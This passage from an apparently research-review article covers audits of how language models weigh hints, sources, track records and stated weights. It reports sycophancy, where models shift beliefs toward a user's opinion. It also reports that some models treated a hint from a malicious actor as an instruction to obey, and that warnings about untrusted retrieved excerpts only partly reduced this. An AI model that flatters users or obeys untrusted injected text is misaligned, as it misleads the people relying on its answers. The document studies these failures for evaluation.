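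Describing the source as untrustworthy in words reduced the hint's influence more than stating its reliability as a number, but not by enough. When Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift toward it fell to about 0.44 in both models. The shift should be zero if the actor does not know the answer and negative if it does. The shift varied widely across questions, and on many of them the models moved away from the suggestion. In some of the reasoning text, a model treated the malicious suggestion as an instruction it had to obey.

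They also placed hints inside a mock excerpt from an external question-and-answer page, much as a retrieval system would. Warning the model that the excerpt was untrusted and telling it not to rely on the suggested answer roughly halved the shifts. The shift for the professor's hint fell from 3.67 to 1.71 in Qwen and from 3.60 to 2.06 in Gemma, and the shift for the dog's hint fell from 2.01 to 0.99 in Qwen and from 3.18 to 1.63 in Gemma. The smallest remaining shift still multiplies the odds of the suggested option by 2.7, so a developer who adds such a warning to a system's prompt should measure how much weight the model still gives the hint.

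### A possible cause in training

Guo and colleagues propose that reward-based training could lead a model to give weight to uninformative sources. Suppose training rewards the model by an amount R whenever it picks the hinted option, and penalises departures from its earlier behaviour with strength β. In theory, the model does best by adding R/β to the log-odds of the hinted option, whether the hint comes from a professor, a dog or a predictor that is always wrong.

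An auditor sees only the trained model, with and without the hint, so the measured shift has three parts:

Δ = A + B − C.

A is the shift the hint caused before training, B is what training added to the option's log-odds when the hint is present, and C is what training added when there is no hint. C is needed because training changes parameters that the model also uses for questions without hints. For example, if a worthless source had A = 0, and training made B = 1.7 and C = 0.5, the shift after training would be 0 + 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2.

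One test of this idea used a small network that answers 800 artificial questions. The network was first trained to give one source no weight and another a shift of 1, then rewarded equally for following either source. The worthless source gained a substantial positive weight, and the informative one kept a larger weight.

This account explains why the models' shifts are too high better than it explains why they are too flat. In theory, B is the same for every source and C does not depend on the source, so both cancel when we subtract the shift at 5% from the shift at 95%. The rise would already have to be small in A, before the reward had any effect, and something else would have to explain it, such as a weak ability to convert percentages into evidence.

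The evidence for the account is also indirect. Guo and colleagues had no access to intermediate versions of the three language models, so they could not measure A, B and C in them. They chose to analyse the artificial network at a stage of training where its curves resembled those of the language models. They acknowledge that the experiment does not establish the cause.

The three models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, because collecting hundreds of full responses per question from larger ones would have cost too much. Larger models may respond more to reliability. In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's test, swapping two sources' track records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points. That is a strong response, but the test doesn't show whether it was the correct size. Nobody has yet checked that in a frontier model by varying a stated error rate in this way.

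### Patterned errors and the model's own answer

A source's overall error rate is not enough if its mistakes follow a pattern. Kawada and Kellis give the general formula. When a source proposes a value, the log-odds of that value against the true answer should shift by

log(r/(1 − r)) − log ν,

where ν is the share of the source's mistakes on that problem that take this particular value. If mistakes spread evenly over K − 1 wrong options, −log ν is log(K − 1) and the earlier formula returns.

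One of their examples is a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. Suppose the calculator is right 90% of the time. If half of its mistakes on this sum come out as 137, the report should shift the log odds of 137 against 127 by log 9 + log 2, or 2.89. If only 1% of them do, the shift should be log 9 + log 100, or 6.80. A report deserves much less weight when it matches a common mistake than when the calculator would hardly ever produce it by mistake. The 90% alone doesn't determine the correct weight, so an auditor's prompt should also say how the source goes wrong, as Guo and colleagues' prompt did.

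Bayes' rule also allows a check that doesn't require knowing the source's error rate. In the line from the previous section, final log-odds = c × starting log-odds + e, the slope c should be 1 however reliable the source is, because new evidence adds to the old log-odds without shrinking them. Kawada and Kellis's estimates of c, which range from 0.20 to 0.65, therefore show a mismatch whatever the source's reliability. At c = 0.4, a model that favoured its own answer by 9 to 1 acts as if it had favoured it by 2.4 to 1. The slope was lower when a value came from a tool than when a user supplied the same value, so models gave their own starting view less weight when the value came from a tool.

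Kawada and Kellis also compared whether models adopted a proposed answer with whether they judged it valid when asked separately. On logic problems where an answer must satisfy a set of constraints, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals that they had correctly judged invalid. One model rejected every invalid proposal when asked to check it, then adopted all of them when solving the problems. An answer that fails the constraints should never be chosen, so the mismatch is clear even without a formula for its size. But because the requests were separate, the models may not have checked the proposals while solving the problems. Correct rejections reduced adoption most where checking took the least work.

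### Benchmarks from the model's own probabilities

Real documents rarely come with an error rate. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, obtain a benchmark by asking the model for the ingredients of Bayes' rule. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, they elicit the probability of X, the probability of E if X happens, and the probability of E if X does not happen. From these they compute what the probability of X should be given E:

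P(X given E) = P(E if X)·P(X) ÷ [P(E if X)·P(X) + P(E if not X)·(1 − P(X))].

The method compares the probability a model reports when asked directly with the probability its other estimates imply. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 60% chance of ending in agreement, and gives a friendly opening a 50% chance of occurring in negotiations that succeed and a 20% chance in those that fail. After a friendly opening, these estimates imply a 0.30/(0.30 + 0.08), or 79%, chance of agreement. If the model reports 90%, it has given the opening more weight than its own estimates justify. This comparison doesn't require knowing how the negotiation ended, so it also suits moral and cultural judgments, which Atwell and colleagues included.

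Atwell and colleagues used the Bayesian standard to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. A user's opinion can be real evidence, so a model that moves towards it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. They therefore compared requests with no opinion, requests in which an unnamed third party predicts X, and requests in which the user predicts X. Sycophancy shifted beliefs across several models and all three tasks. Its effect on accuracy, measured against the Bayesian answer, depended on how the model already responded to evidence. For most models that already moved too far, the user's opinion increased the error. A model that moves too little can end up closer to the Bayesian answer when the user pushes it in the right direction, but only because the two errors offset each other.

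If the computed and reported probabilities disagree, at least one of the model's numbers is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The computed probability is especially sensitive to the conditional probabilities. In the negotiation example, changing 20% to 10% raises it from 79% to 88%, which would remove most of the apparent mismatch. Because all these numbers are the model's own reports, an auditor testing whether a decision agrees with them would need to replace the final reported probability with a measured choice, such as how often the model recommends signing the contract.

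### How many observations a belief is worth

As the coin example in the first section showed, a belief with more evidence behind it should move less when new evidence arrives. Suppose two systems both give a coin a 50% chance of heads and both report basing this on 64 tosses. They then see 16 new tosses with 4 heads. The first system gives its belief the full weight of 64 tosses, so it moves to (32 + 4 + 1)/(64 + 16 + 2), or 45%. If the second behaves as if its belief rested on only 9 tosses, it moves to (4.5 + 4 + 1)/(9 + 16 + 2), or 35%.

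Li and colleagues turned this difference into a measure. Suppose an ideal observer has seen n tosses, of which a proportion π were heads, and then sees m more with a proportion κ of heads. Starting from no knowledge of the coin, the observer's estimate is

(1 + nπ + mκ)/(n + m + 2).

The estimate rises with the old proportion π at a rate of a = n/(n + m + 2), and with the new proportion κ at a rate of S = m/(n + m + 2). Dividing the first rate by the second gives n/m, so

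w = m·a/S

recovers n, the number of tosses behind the belief. To apply this to a model, the researchers vary both proportions across many prompts, regress the model's final estimates on them and insert the two slopes. If a model keeps 0.5 of the old proportion and responds to 16 new tosses with a slope of 0.4, its old belief is worth 16 × 0.5/0.4, or 20 tosses. A model that compresses all its estimates towards 50% shrinks both slopes alike, which leaves w unchanged.

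The study covered nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed the results of 64 coin tosses in order, and others gave only the totals, such as 32 heads and 32 tails. An ideal observer learns the same thing from either, so a model's belief should carry the weight of 64 tosses. Across the models and two ways of asking for the estimate, beliefs carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the models were given the full list, and 9 to 151 when they were given only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

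In the three smallest models, the stated number of tosses had too little effect on a summary's weight. When the total rose from 8 to 64, the weight changed by a factor of 0.7 to 3.5, rather than 8, depending on the model and the question. Qwen and Gemma responded similarly weakly to stated accuracy. Some larger models overreacted. In Qwen3.8-27B, the same increase in tosses raised a summary's weight 15-fold under one question.

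The wording of the question also changed the weight. Li and colleagues asked either for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or for the chance of heads on the next toss. The answers should differ only by a factor of 100. Yet Qwen3.5-397B gave the same summary of 64 tosses the weight of 9 tosses under the expected-number question and 25 under the next-toss question. An auditor should therefore measure w with the question that the real system will answer.

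Li and colleagues argue that these models estimate the weight of their evidence afresh each time from the text in their context, rather than keeping a running count. Their steering experiments fit this account. They added a pattern to the internal activity of two 8-billion-parameter models, which shifted the predictions as a different record of tosses would have. Sixteen new tosses then removed at least three quarters of the added shift, but slightly less than three fifths of the effect of a natural record. An unrelated passage of the same length did not remove the shift. The result did not generalize to Qwen3.8-27B, where the added shift lasted at least as well as the effect of a natural record.

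Writing out the counts largely restored the correct weight. When three of the open models reasoned in text before answering, 64 tosses had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they came as a record or as a summary. Nearly all the reasoning texts stated the old counts, added the new ones and computed a proportion from the total. If a model miscounted, its answer usually followed the wrong count, as Qwen3.8-27B's did in 179 of the 183 cases where the miscount would change the answer. Counting a long record took a median of 1,926 to 11,149 tokens depending on the model, more than twice as many as a summary needed.

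Three proprietary models did better than the open ones when asked for only a number. The table shows the weight that the models tested with this format gave to 64 tosses. These figures are not directly comparable with the ranges above.

| Model | Record, expected number | Summary, expected number | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 57 | 30 | 23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18 | 103 | 16 | 44 |
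| GPT-6 Sol | 67 | 49 | 72 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59 | 59 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

GPT-6 Sol gave full records about the right weight but discounted summaries. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to correct on both. Li and colleagues ran GPT and Gemini with reasoning off, although Gemini still used some reasoning tokens on 5% of prompts. Claude's reasoning cannot be switched off, and it used a median of 156 reasoning tokens, so its result may come partly from writing out counts. We can't tell from this comparison why these models do better, since their designs and training are not public.

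These differences matter when an assistant replaces a long history with a short summary to save space. Even if the summary preserves the current estimate and states the number of observations, the assistant may revise the estimate too quickly or too slowly. A fixed correction would not help, because the direction of the error varies between models. It is safer to add a few new observations to both the full history and the summary and check that the two estimates change in the same way.

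A statement such as "the chance of heads is 25%" comes with no count of observations, so the correct weight depends on assumptions about its source. When the prompt also said how often the source had been accurate, the three open models that reasoned in text used different rules. Qwen3.8-27B most often relied on the new tosses alone, Qwen3-32B most often weighed up whether the source was right or wrong, and Qwen3.5-122B often combined the stated chance with the tosses according to the source's accuracy. An auditor should specify the intended rule before calling any of these answers a mismatch.

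### When evidence is missing or conflicting

A medical case or a research question usually lacks the exact answer that the coin has at every step, but an auditor can still remove some of the evidence and check whether the model's reported confidence falls as much as its success rate. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) calls the requirement behind this check evidence-state calibration. For every set of evidence, the model's confidence before answering should equal its chance of answering correctly, so a change in the evidence should change both by the same amount.

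A model can be calibrated in the ordinary sense even if its confidence doesn't reflect how much evidence it has. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time with half the evidence and 100% of the time with all of it. If the two situations are equally common and it reports 60% confidence in both, it is calibrated on average, but its confidence can't be used to decide whether to look for the other half.

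The researchers tested four models on two medical datasets and on questions that require linking facts from three paragraphs. They estimated the chance of success from ten sampled answers for each set of evidence. They measured confidence using the token probabilities of two replies, one meaning "answer now" and the other "seek more information".

Without special training, this confidence rose as relevant paragraphs were added, whether or not they made the question answerable. On questions where each fact leads to the next, average confidence was 0.71 with the first two relevant paragraphs, while the success rate was 0.06. Every prompt in this comparison had three paragraphs, with irrelevant ones replacing any relevant ones left out, so prompt length did not cause the rise.

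One medical case involved a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Given the history and an X-ray, Qwen3.5-9B named the disease in 4 of 10 attempts, with a confidence of 0.99. Adding a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis, raised its success to 10 out of 10 but its confidence only to 1.00.

Li, Shung and Stadie then trained the models to report confidence that matched their success rates on many sets of evidence. The average confidence after two paragraphs fell from 0.71 to 0.16. In the newborn's case, confidence was now 0.51 before the biopsy and 0.97 after it. The trained model still made some errors, such as reporting 0.50 with the history alone when it succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts. A separate 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the successes and failures of Kimi K2.6, predicted them about as well as Kimi's own trained confidence did.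 Like the observers' results in the psychology experiments, this suggests that accurate confidence here requires little inside knowledge of how the answering model works.

A model's confidence may reflect missing evidence better than conflicting evidence. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 artificial cases of patients with either probable Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. The evidence in each case was clear, incomplete or conflicting. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave a diagnosis and a confidence for each case under three prompt formats. In a regression that controlled for the overall strength of the evidence, missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points, while conflict had almost no effect.

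In the raw averages for cases with a correct diagnosis, missing information lowered accuracy by about 6 points and confidence by about 11. Conflicting symptoms lowered accuracy by about 14 points but confidence by only about 6. The regression probably doesn't show this drop in confidence because conflicting symptoms also reduce the overall strength of the evidence, which the regression holds constant.

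All errors under conflict came from moderate Alzheimer-type cases, where Nazzal found 44% accuracy and 73% average confidence. These figures come from nine answers to three case descriptions, too few to establish a general weakness. When Nazzal repeated the test with GPT-5.5, it diagnosed every case correctly, so comparing its confidence with its errors would require harder cases.

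## Checking trust ratings of sources against choices between them

Most assistants don't know their sources' error rates, so they can report only ratings, which imply only an order of trust. To test that order, an auditor first asks for the ratings, then starts a fresh conversation, asks a question on which two of the sources disagree, and swaps the sources' labels. Suppose an assistant rates a government registry 9 out of 10 and a social media user 4. If it chooses an answer more often when the answer is attributed to the social media user than when it is attributed to the registry, its choices contradict its ratings.

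Researchers who study how people use machines also separate trust from reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty and reliance as a choice about how to behave. Whether someone should rely on an adviser also depends on the task and on how accurate the advice is, so a person can trust an adviser in general but sensibly ignore them in a particular case.

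The fresh conversation matters because asking for a rating can change the decision that follows, as Kanaan, Lee and colleagues found. But once the two requests are separate, they may differ in a way that would justify different answers. For example, if the system sees evidence about the sources only when it chooses between them, it may reasonably rank them in a different order.

### Ratings and bets on experts and algorithms

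Bo and colleagues ran both parts of the test in mid-2024 on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The models rated a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. The researchers collected 100 sets of ratings per model and gave no information about how well either adviser performed. On average, every model rated the expert higher, by between 5 points out of 100 (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 (Llama 3 70B). Five of the models rated the expert higher on every task.

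The bets covered six of the 27 tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and predicting students' performance. Each prompt showed ten past predictions from an algorithm and ten from a human expert, along with the actual outcomes, then asked the model to bet $100 on one of them for the next case. One adviser was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the more accurate one in half of the prompts. A model that followed the records would have bet on each adviser equally often. Instead, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when predicting students' performance. They favoured the algorithm least for heart disease, where they chose it 53% of the time, chose the cardiologist 35% of the time, and expressed no preference in the rest. When the researchers labelled both advisers as algorithms, the models had no consistent favourite, so the labels caused the bias,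 not the prompt's layout.

To compare the ratings with the bets, Bo and colleagues counted a rating as a choice of the human whenever the model rated the human expert higher. For the six tasks common to both, they divided the share of ratings that favoured the human by the share of bets that did. The median ratio across the models was 2.62, and the ratios ranged from 1.29 for Claude 3 Sonnet to 8.52 for Claude 3 Haiku.

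A model can have a ratio above 1 without a mismatch. Suppose it always rates experts higher when it knows nothing about their performance, and always bets on the adviser with the better record. It would favour the human in all its ratings and half its bets, which gives a ratio of 2. The median of 2.62 is not far above that. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a mismatch. The records favoured each adviser equally often, so a model that trusts experts more should, if anything, have erred towards the expert. Six of the eight models favoured experts in their ratings and algorithms in their bets. On the six shared tasks, Claude 3 Sonnet leaned towards the algorithm in both ratings and bets, and Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards the human in both.

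The two requests differed in more than the track records, because the bets also involved money and required one of two answers instead of a number. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make a direct comparison difficult, and point out that studies of people also tend to use different methods for the two parts.

Some evidence suggests that the track records mattered. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models how other people or LLMs had answered a yes-or-no question, but not how often those sources had been right before. On reading questions, the models gave the wrong answer 37% of the time when told that nine experts agreed on it, 16% when told that nine other LLMs did, and about 11% when shown no answers from others. In another test, the models were told that one expert and one LLM disagreed. When a model changed its original answer, it switched to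 the expert's answer in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the task.

These models therefore favoured human experts in their choices, as the models in the older study did in their ratings. Being an expert mattered more than being human, since nine friends had about as much influence as nine LLMs. The comparison with the bets is not exact, because the models were different and may treat "other LLMs" differently from "an algorithm". Bo and colleagues found that models rated an "LLM agent" lower than a plain algorithm.

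Four requests, asking a given model for a rating and a bet with and without track records, would settle whether the records explain the reversal. If the model has seen the records, still rates the expert higher and then bets on the algorithm, the records can't explain it.

In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the original experiment on six newer models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each family. The average ratings of experts and algorithms were now nearly equal, although all six models rated the algorithm higher more than half the time. The bets were much more accurate. According to the fitted regressions, the chance that a smaller model would bet on the human when the human had the better record rose from about 31% to about 93%. A lean towards algorithms remained, but its statistical significance was borderline.

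The ratio fell below 1 in all six models, so they favoured humans slightly less often in their ratings than in their bets. A model would produce the same result if it rated algorithms higher without evidence but followed the records once it had them. The rerun is therefore only weak evidence of a mismatch in these models, and the 2024 figures are a poor guide to current models.

### Ratings and choices between documents

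Schuster and colleagues compared ratings with choices under better-matched conditions. They left track records out of both parts of their test and, in each part, read the model's probabilities for two answer options. The choices came from their experiment with conflicting tables, in which 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. For the ratings, they removed the tables and asked directly which of two sources was more credible, using 20 phrasings and presenting each pair of sources in both orders.

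They made this comparison for 15 contrasts, such as a government agency against a newspaper or an older person against a younger one. With 13 models, that gave 195 comparisons:

| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The rating pointed the same way as the choices and was significantly stronger | 139 |
| The rating and the choices pointed in opposite directions, both significantly | 38 |
| Neither of these | 18 |

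The 139 stronger ratings are not mismatches in themselves. A direct question about credibility gives the model only two names to consider, while a choice between tables also depends on the tables' order and content, so the same level of trust could easily have a smaller effect on the choice. The 38 reversals, about a fifth of the total, are stronger evidence of a mismatch because the choices favored the source the model had rated less credible.

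Most reversals occurred where a model's choices were unusual. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, were the only models whose choices favoured younger people over older ones, and both favoured older people when asked directly. As a result, agreement between models was higher for ratings (0.77) than for choices (0.59), on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of people's reports may also fit this pattern. The models may be repeating a common view of which sources deserve trust, which matches their own choices only when those choices are typical. An auditor can test this by checking whether a model's ratings predict its own choices better than another model's ratings do. Schuster and colleagues did not report such a test.

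When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose one of the tables most of the time, and 11 of the 13 ranked the four main types of source as before. This suggests that the models' preferences for certain sources are not just a result of being forced to pick an answer.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 mostly small models on real news outlets, academic venues and online shops. They first asked directly which of two sources was better. They then attached the sources' names to two articles, papers or products with equivalent content and asked which of those was better. The agreement between the two resulting rankings of sources varied widely, depending on both the model and the kind of source. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, seemed to favour news outlets with fewer followers when asked directly,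 but gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between articles.

Some disagreement between ratings and choices is reasonable because trust depends on the topic. In the same study, models chose a paper labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, and 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. No single rating of the journal could match both figures, so an auditor should ask how much the model trusts a source on the topic of the later choice.

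A model's choice between sources can also depend on how they are identified. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% of those that used its handle on the social network X. If the rating request uses a name and the documents use a handle or a web address, the auditor may be measuring whether the model recognises the source rather than whether its choices match its trust ratings.

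### Repetition can outweigh trust

Every model in Schuster and colleagues' experiment abandoned the government's answer once a social media user's table appeared twice. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, so a model that rates the government higher has no reason to switch. Agreement between two users does add some evidence, but attributing the second copy to a different user moved preferences only slightly more, by 34 points instead of 30. Models also usually preferred two copies of an unattributed table to a single table with a named source, although they had preferred the named source when each table appeared once.

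Schuster and colleagues first tried to fix this by telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. The instruction weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model consistently returned to its original order of preference.

They then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer to a prompt with a repeated table as the original model had given without the repetition. The training also penalised changes to its answers when nothing was repeated. To see whether the effect would carry over to other kinds of sources, they used newspapers and named individuals in the training examples, and government agencies and social media users in the test.

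Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 in conflicts between government and social media tables. In conflicts between a government table and an unattributed one, the effect fell from 46 points to 10, though the model's original preference for the government table also weakened, from 30 points to 22.

This training preserves whatever preferences the model already had, so it would not correct the reversals between ratings and choices. It has also been tested only once, on a small model with simple tables, where deleting the duplicates would have worked as well. Duplicates are harder to remove from real collections, because copies are rarely identical and documents that make the same claim may be independent reports of it.

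### Changing choices with instructions or ratings

Operators may want a system to ignore a source's identity. Khan and colleagues tested whether an instruction can achieve this, using 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. For each event, the models had to choose one of the three articles. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed their choices, and they chose right-leaning articles more often when these carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the bias and sometimes increased it.

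Instructions worked better when the task was to choose a seller on Amazon. Telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price raised how often it picked the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%, and telling it to prioritise delivery time raised how often it picked the fastest offer from 54% to 69%. Khan and colleagues consider these results consistent with the news experiment, because the shopping instructions specified a factor to follow, while the news instruction was to disregard a preference the model already had. An operator who tells a system to ignore sources should therefore swap the source labels with the instruction in place and measure how much they still affect the system's choices.

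Another approach is to have the model rate the sources and remove the low-rated ones before it answers. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested this in *AuthorityBench* on 120 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and current affairs. Each question came with ten web pages, deliberately chosen from both prominent and obscure sites. Five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters first answered from all ten pages, with the web addresses visible. In the alternative procedure, each model rated the authority of each address from 0 to 9 and then answered from only the three highest-rated pages.

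Accuracy rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in all five models, for instance from 58% to 75% in Qwen3-14B. Keeping only the three pages that the model rated most relevant also shortened the prompt, but it improved accuracy in just one model, so a shorter prompt does not explain the gain.

The models could rate sources well enough to improve their answers, but they did not make full use of this ability when all ten pages were in the prompt. They may have judged the sources correctly but given those judgments too little weight, or they may have judged the sources less well while answering. Yao and colleagues also found that all five models rated sites less accurately when asked to rate ten at once with text from the pages included, which makes the second explanation plausible. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation between its ratings and PageRank, a measure of a site's prominence based on links from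 other sites, fell from 0.66 to 0.27. The answering prompt also contained the text of all ten pages, so the judgment a model used when answering may differ from its rating based on web addresses alone.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong use of beliefs

A system can rely on the wrong source because it misjudges how reliable the source is, or because it judges reliability correctly but still decides poorly. Better information about the source helps in the first case but may not in the second. In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's experiment, Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the source with the better track record, but its choices did not change when the records were swapped, which suggests that it held a correct belief and used it poorly.

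Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which the best decision can be calculated exactly. In each, a model makes three decisions about whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or use an alternative. The prompt states how the partner's performance varies and what every action and failure costs.

One scenario shows how a belief leads to a decision. A partner handles three jobs and is either good or weak at each type of work. It succeeds 90% of the time at work it is good at and 30% of the time at work it is weak at. The model starts with a 70% chance that the partner is good at the type of work in the first and last jobs. If the first job succeeds, Bayes' rule raises this to 87.5%. A software change may then alter the partner's ability, which brings the figure down to 72.5%. The chance that the partner succeeds at the last job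 is therefore

0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275 = 0.735.

The last job has a 73.5% chance of success and a failure costs 12, so delegating it has an expected cost of 12 × (1 − 0.735), or 3.18. This is less than the 3.50 cost of a guaranteed backup, so the model should delegate. If the first job had failed, the chance of success on the last one would be 51% and the expected cost of delegating would be 5.88, so the model should pay for the backup.

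These costs determine which action a reported probability supports. On the last job, delegating is cheaper on average whenever the chance of success exceeds 1 − 3.5/12, or about 71%. If a model reports 60% and delegates, its choice contradicts its report, even if the true figure is 73.5%. Buying the backup would be consistent with that report, although the report would be too low. If the backup cost only 3.00, the threshold would be 75%, and a model that correctly estimated a 73.5% chance of success should buy it. Buying the backup is therefore not by itself a sign of distrust.

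For 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang ran a second version that supplied the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states at every decision, rather than asking the models to report their beliefs. A model that still chooses badly has failed either to use the correct figures or to work out their consequences. The table shows how often each model chose optimally at all three stages of the original 324 scenarios, and how its decisions changed in the 24 scenarios with exact probabilities. The last three columns include only decisions with the same preceding history and a valid answer in both versions.

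| Model | Optimal throughout | Decisions compared | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 67 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 59 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 57 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 46 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 39 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally throughout 314 of the 324 scenarios without being given the probabilities, so it must usually have inferred reliability well enough and acted on it correctly. Other models sometimes chose badly even when given the exact probabilities. In the 46 decisions compared, Claude Haiku 4.5 made eight errors without the probabilities and seven with them, because it corrected six errors but made five new ones. Those seven errors can't be due to missing information about the partner. The changes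 between versions are less informative, because Chu and Huang ran each version only once and a model might have changed some of its decisions on a second run of the same version.

A test of order alone would miss some poor decisions. Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of partner histories to check whether models change their decisions when the evidence warrants it. In one pair, the partner either passed or failed a quality check under a basic contract. After a pass, the cheapest option was to keep that contract, and after a failure it was to switch to a more expensive one that rewards performance. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract, which offers even more protection, after a failure. Both relied on the partner more after a pass than after a failure, as a consistent order of trust requires, but bought too much protection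 each time.

Counting how often a system tests a partner can be misleading for a similar reason. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where the best first move was to skip it. In 18 of those 29, even a free test could not have reduced later costs. But when Sonnet could learn about a partner by giving it work and observing the result, at a slightly higher immediate cost, it chose the cheaper, less informative option in 14 of 15 scenarios. An auditor who looked only at the tests might conclude that Sonnet distrusts its partners, but poor judgment about when information is worth its price would explain both results.

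## Checking declared attribute and criterion weights against decisions

Besides rating its sources, an assistant can report how much weight it gives each factor in a decision, or its operator can set those weights in advance. In either case, an auditor can use regression to recover the weights behind a series of choices and compare them with the declared ones. A self-reported weight may describe the system inaccurately. If the operator set the weights, the auditor also needs to know whether there were enough of them to determine the decision.

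### Reporting weights learned from examples

Like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, a model may report what usually matters in such decisions rather than what mattered in its own. Plunkett and colleagues dealt with this by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of purchase, such as Macbeth choosing between condos and Thor between refrigerators, and drew five weights at random for each. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and had three steps:

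1. The researchers computed 50 choices per character from the weights and trained the models on the resulting 5,000 examples. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
2. Each trained model made 50 new choices per character, every one in a separate conversation. A regression on these choices recovered the weights the model was using.
3. In other conversations, the researchers showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it write down a choice. They averaged ten reports per character.

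The recovered weights correlated with the assigned ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences. The reported weights correlated with the recovered ones at .54 and .50, respectively. The models could not have inferred these weights from their own choices, because the conversations in which they reported them contained no choices. They also could not have guessed them from common sense, because the correlations were .10 and −.01 when the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the preferences.

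Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report accurately. They used the correct weights for 50 characters as examples, tested the models on the other 50, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to .74 and .75, not far below the .80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes.

This training also improved the models' reports about preferences that nobody had instilled. The researchers introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and let the models decide what each would like. Training raised the correlation between reported and recovered weights from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o mini. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than that of the first experiment, because common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports.

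A model can learn to choose by a set of weights without learning to report them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Before training, the reports of all but the smallest model matched their choices better than chance, probably because both followed common sense. Every model then learned the random preferences well, with correlations of about .9 between assigned and recovered weights. Only the 32-billion-parameter model's reports began to reflect these preferences. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices ended up negative.

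In another training run of the largest model, its choices followed the assigned weights long before its reports did. At an early stage, the weights recovered from its choices correlated .82 with the assigned weights but only .25 with the reported ones. After further training on choices alone, the figures were .92 and .83. An audit would have found a large mismatch in the early version and a small one in the later version, so its result applies only to the version tested.

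### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for 29% of the variation in the recovered weights (.54 squared), and a correlation of .74 means that they account for 55%. If both sets of weights followed a bell curve, reports with a correlation of .54 would put two randomly chosen attributes in the right order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At .74, this would rise to about 77%.

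Some of the shortfall is measurement error, because each set of five weights was estimated from only 50 choices. If a fifth of the variation in those estimates were noise, the correlation between the reported weights and the true weights would be about .60 rather than .54. The .54 also pools 500 attributes from 100 kinds of purchase, so a model could describe its choices of condos well and its choices of refrigerators badly and still produce the same overall correlation.

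Even a perfect correlation can hide a serious error. The weights in this example are invented:

| Attribute | Weight recovered from choices | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 80 | 60 |
| Daylight | 40 | 50 |
| Ceiling height | 0 | 40 |

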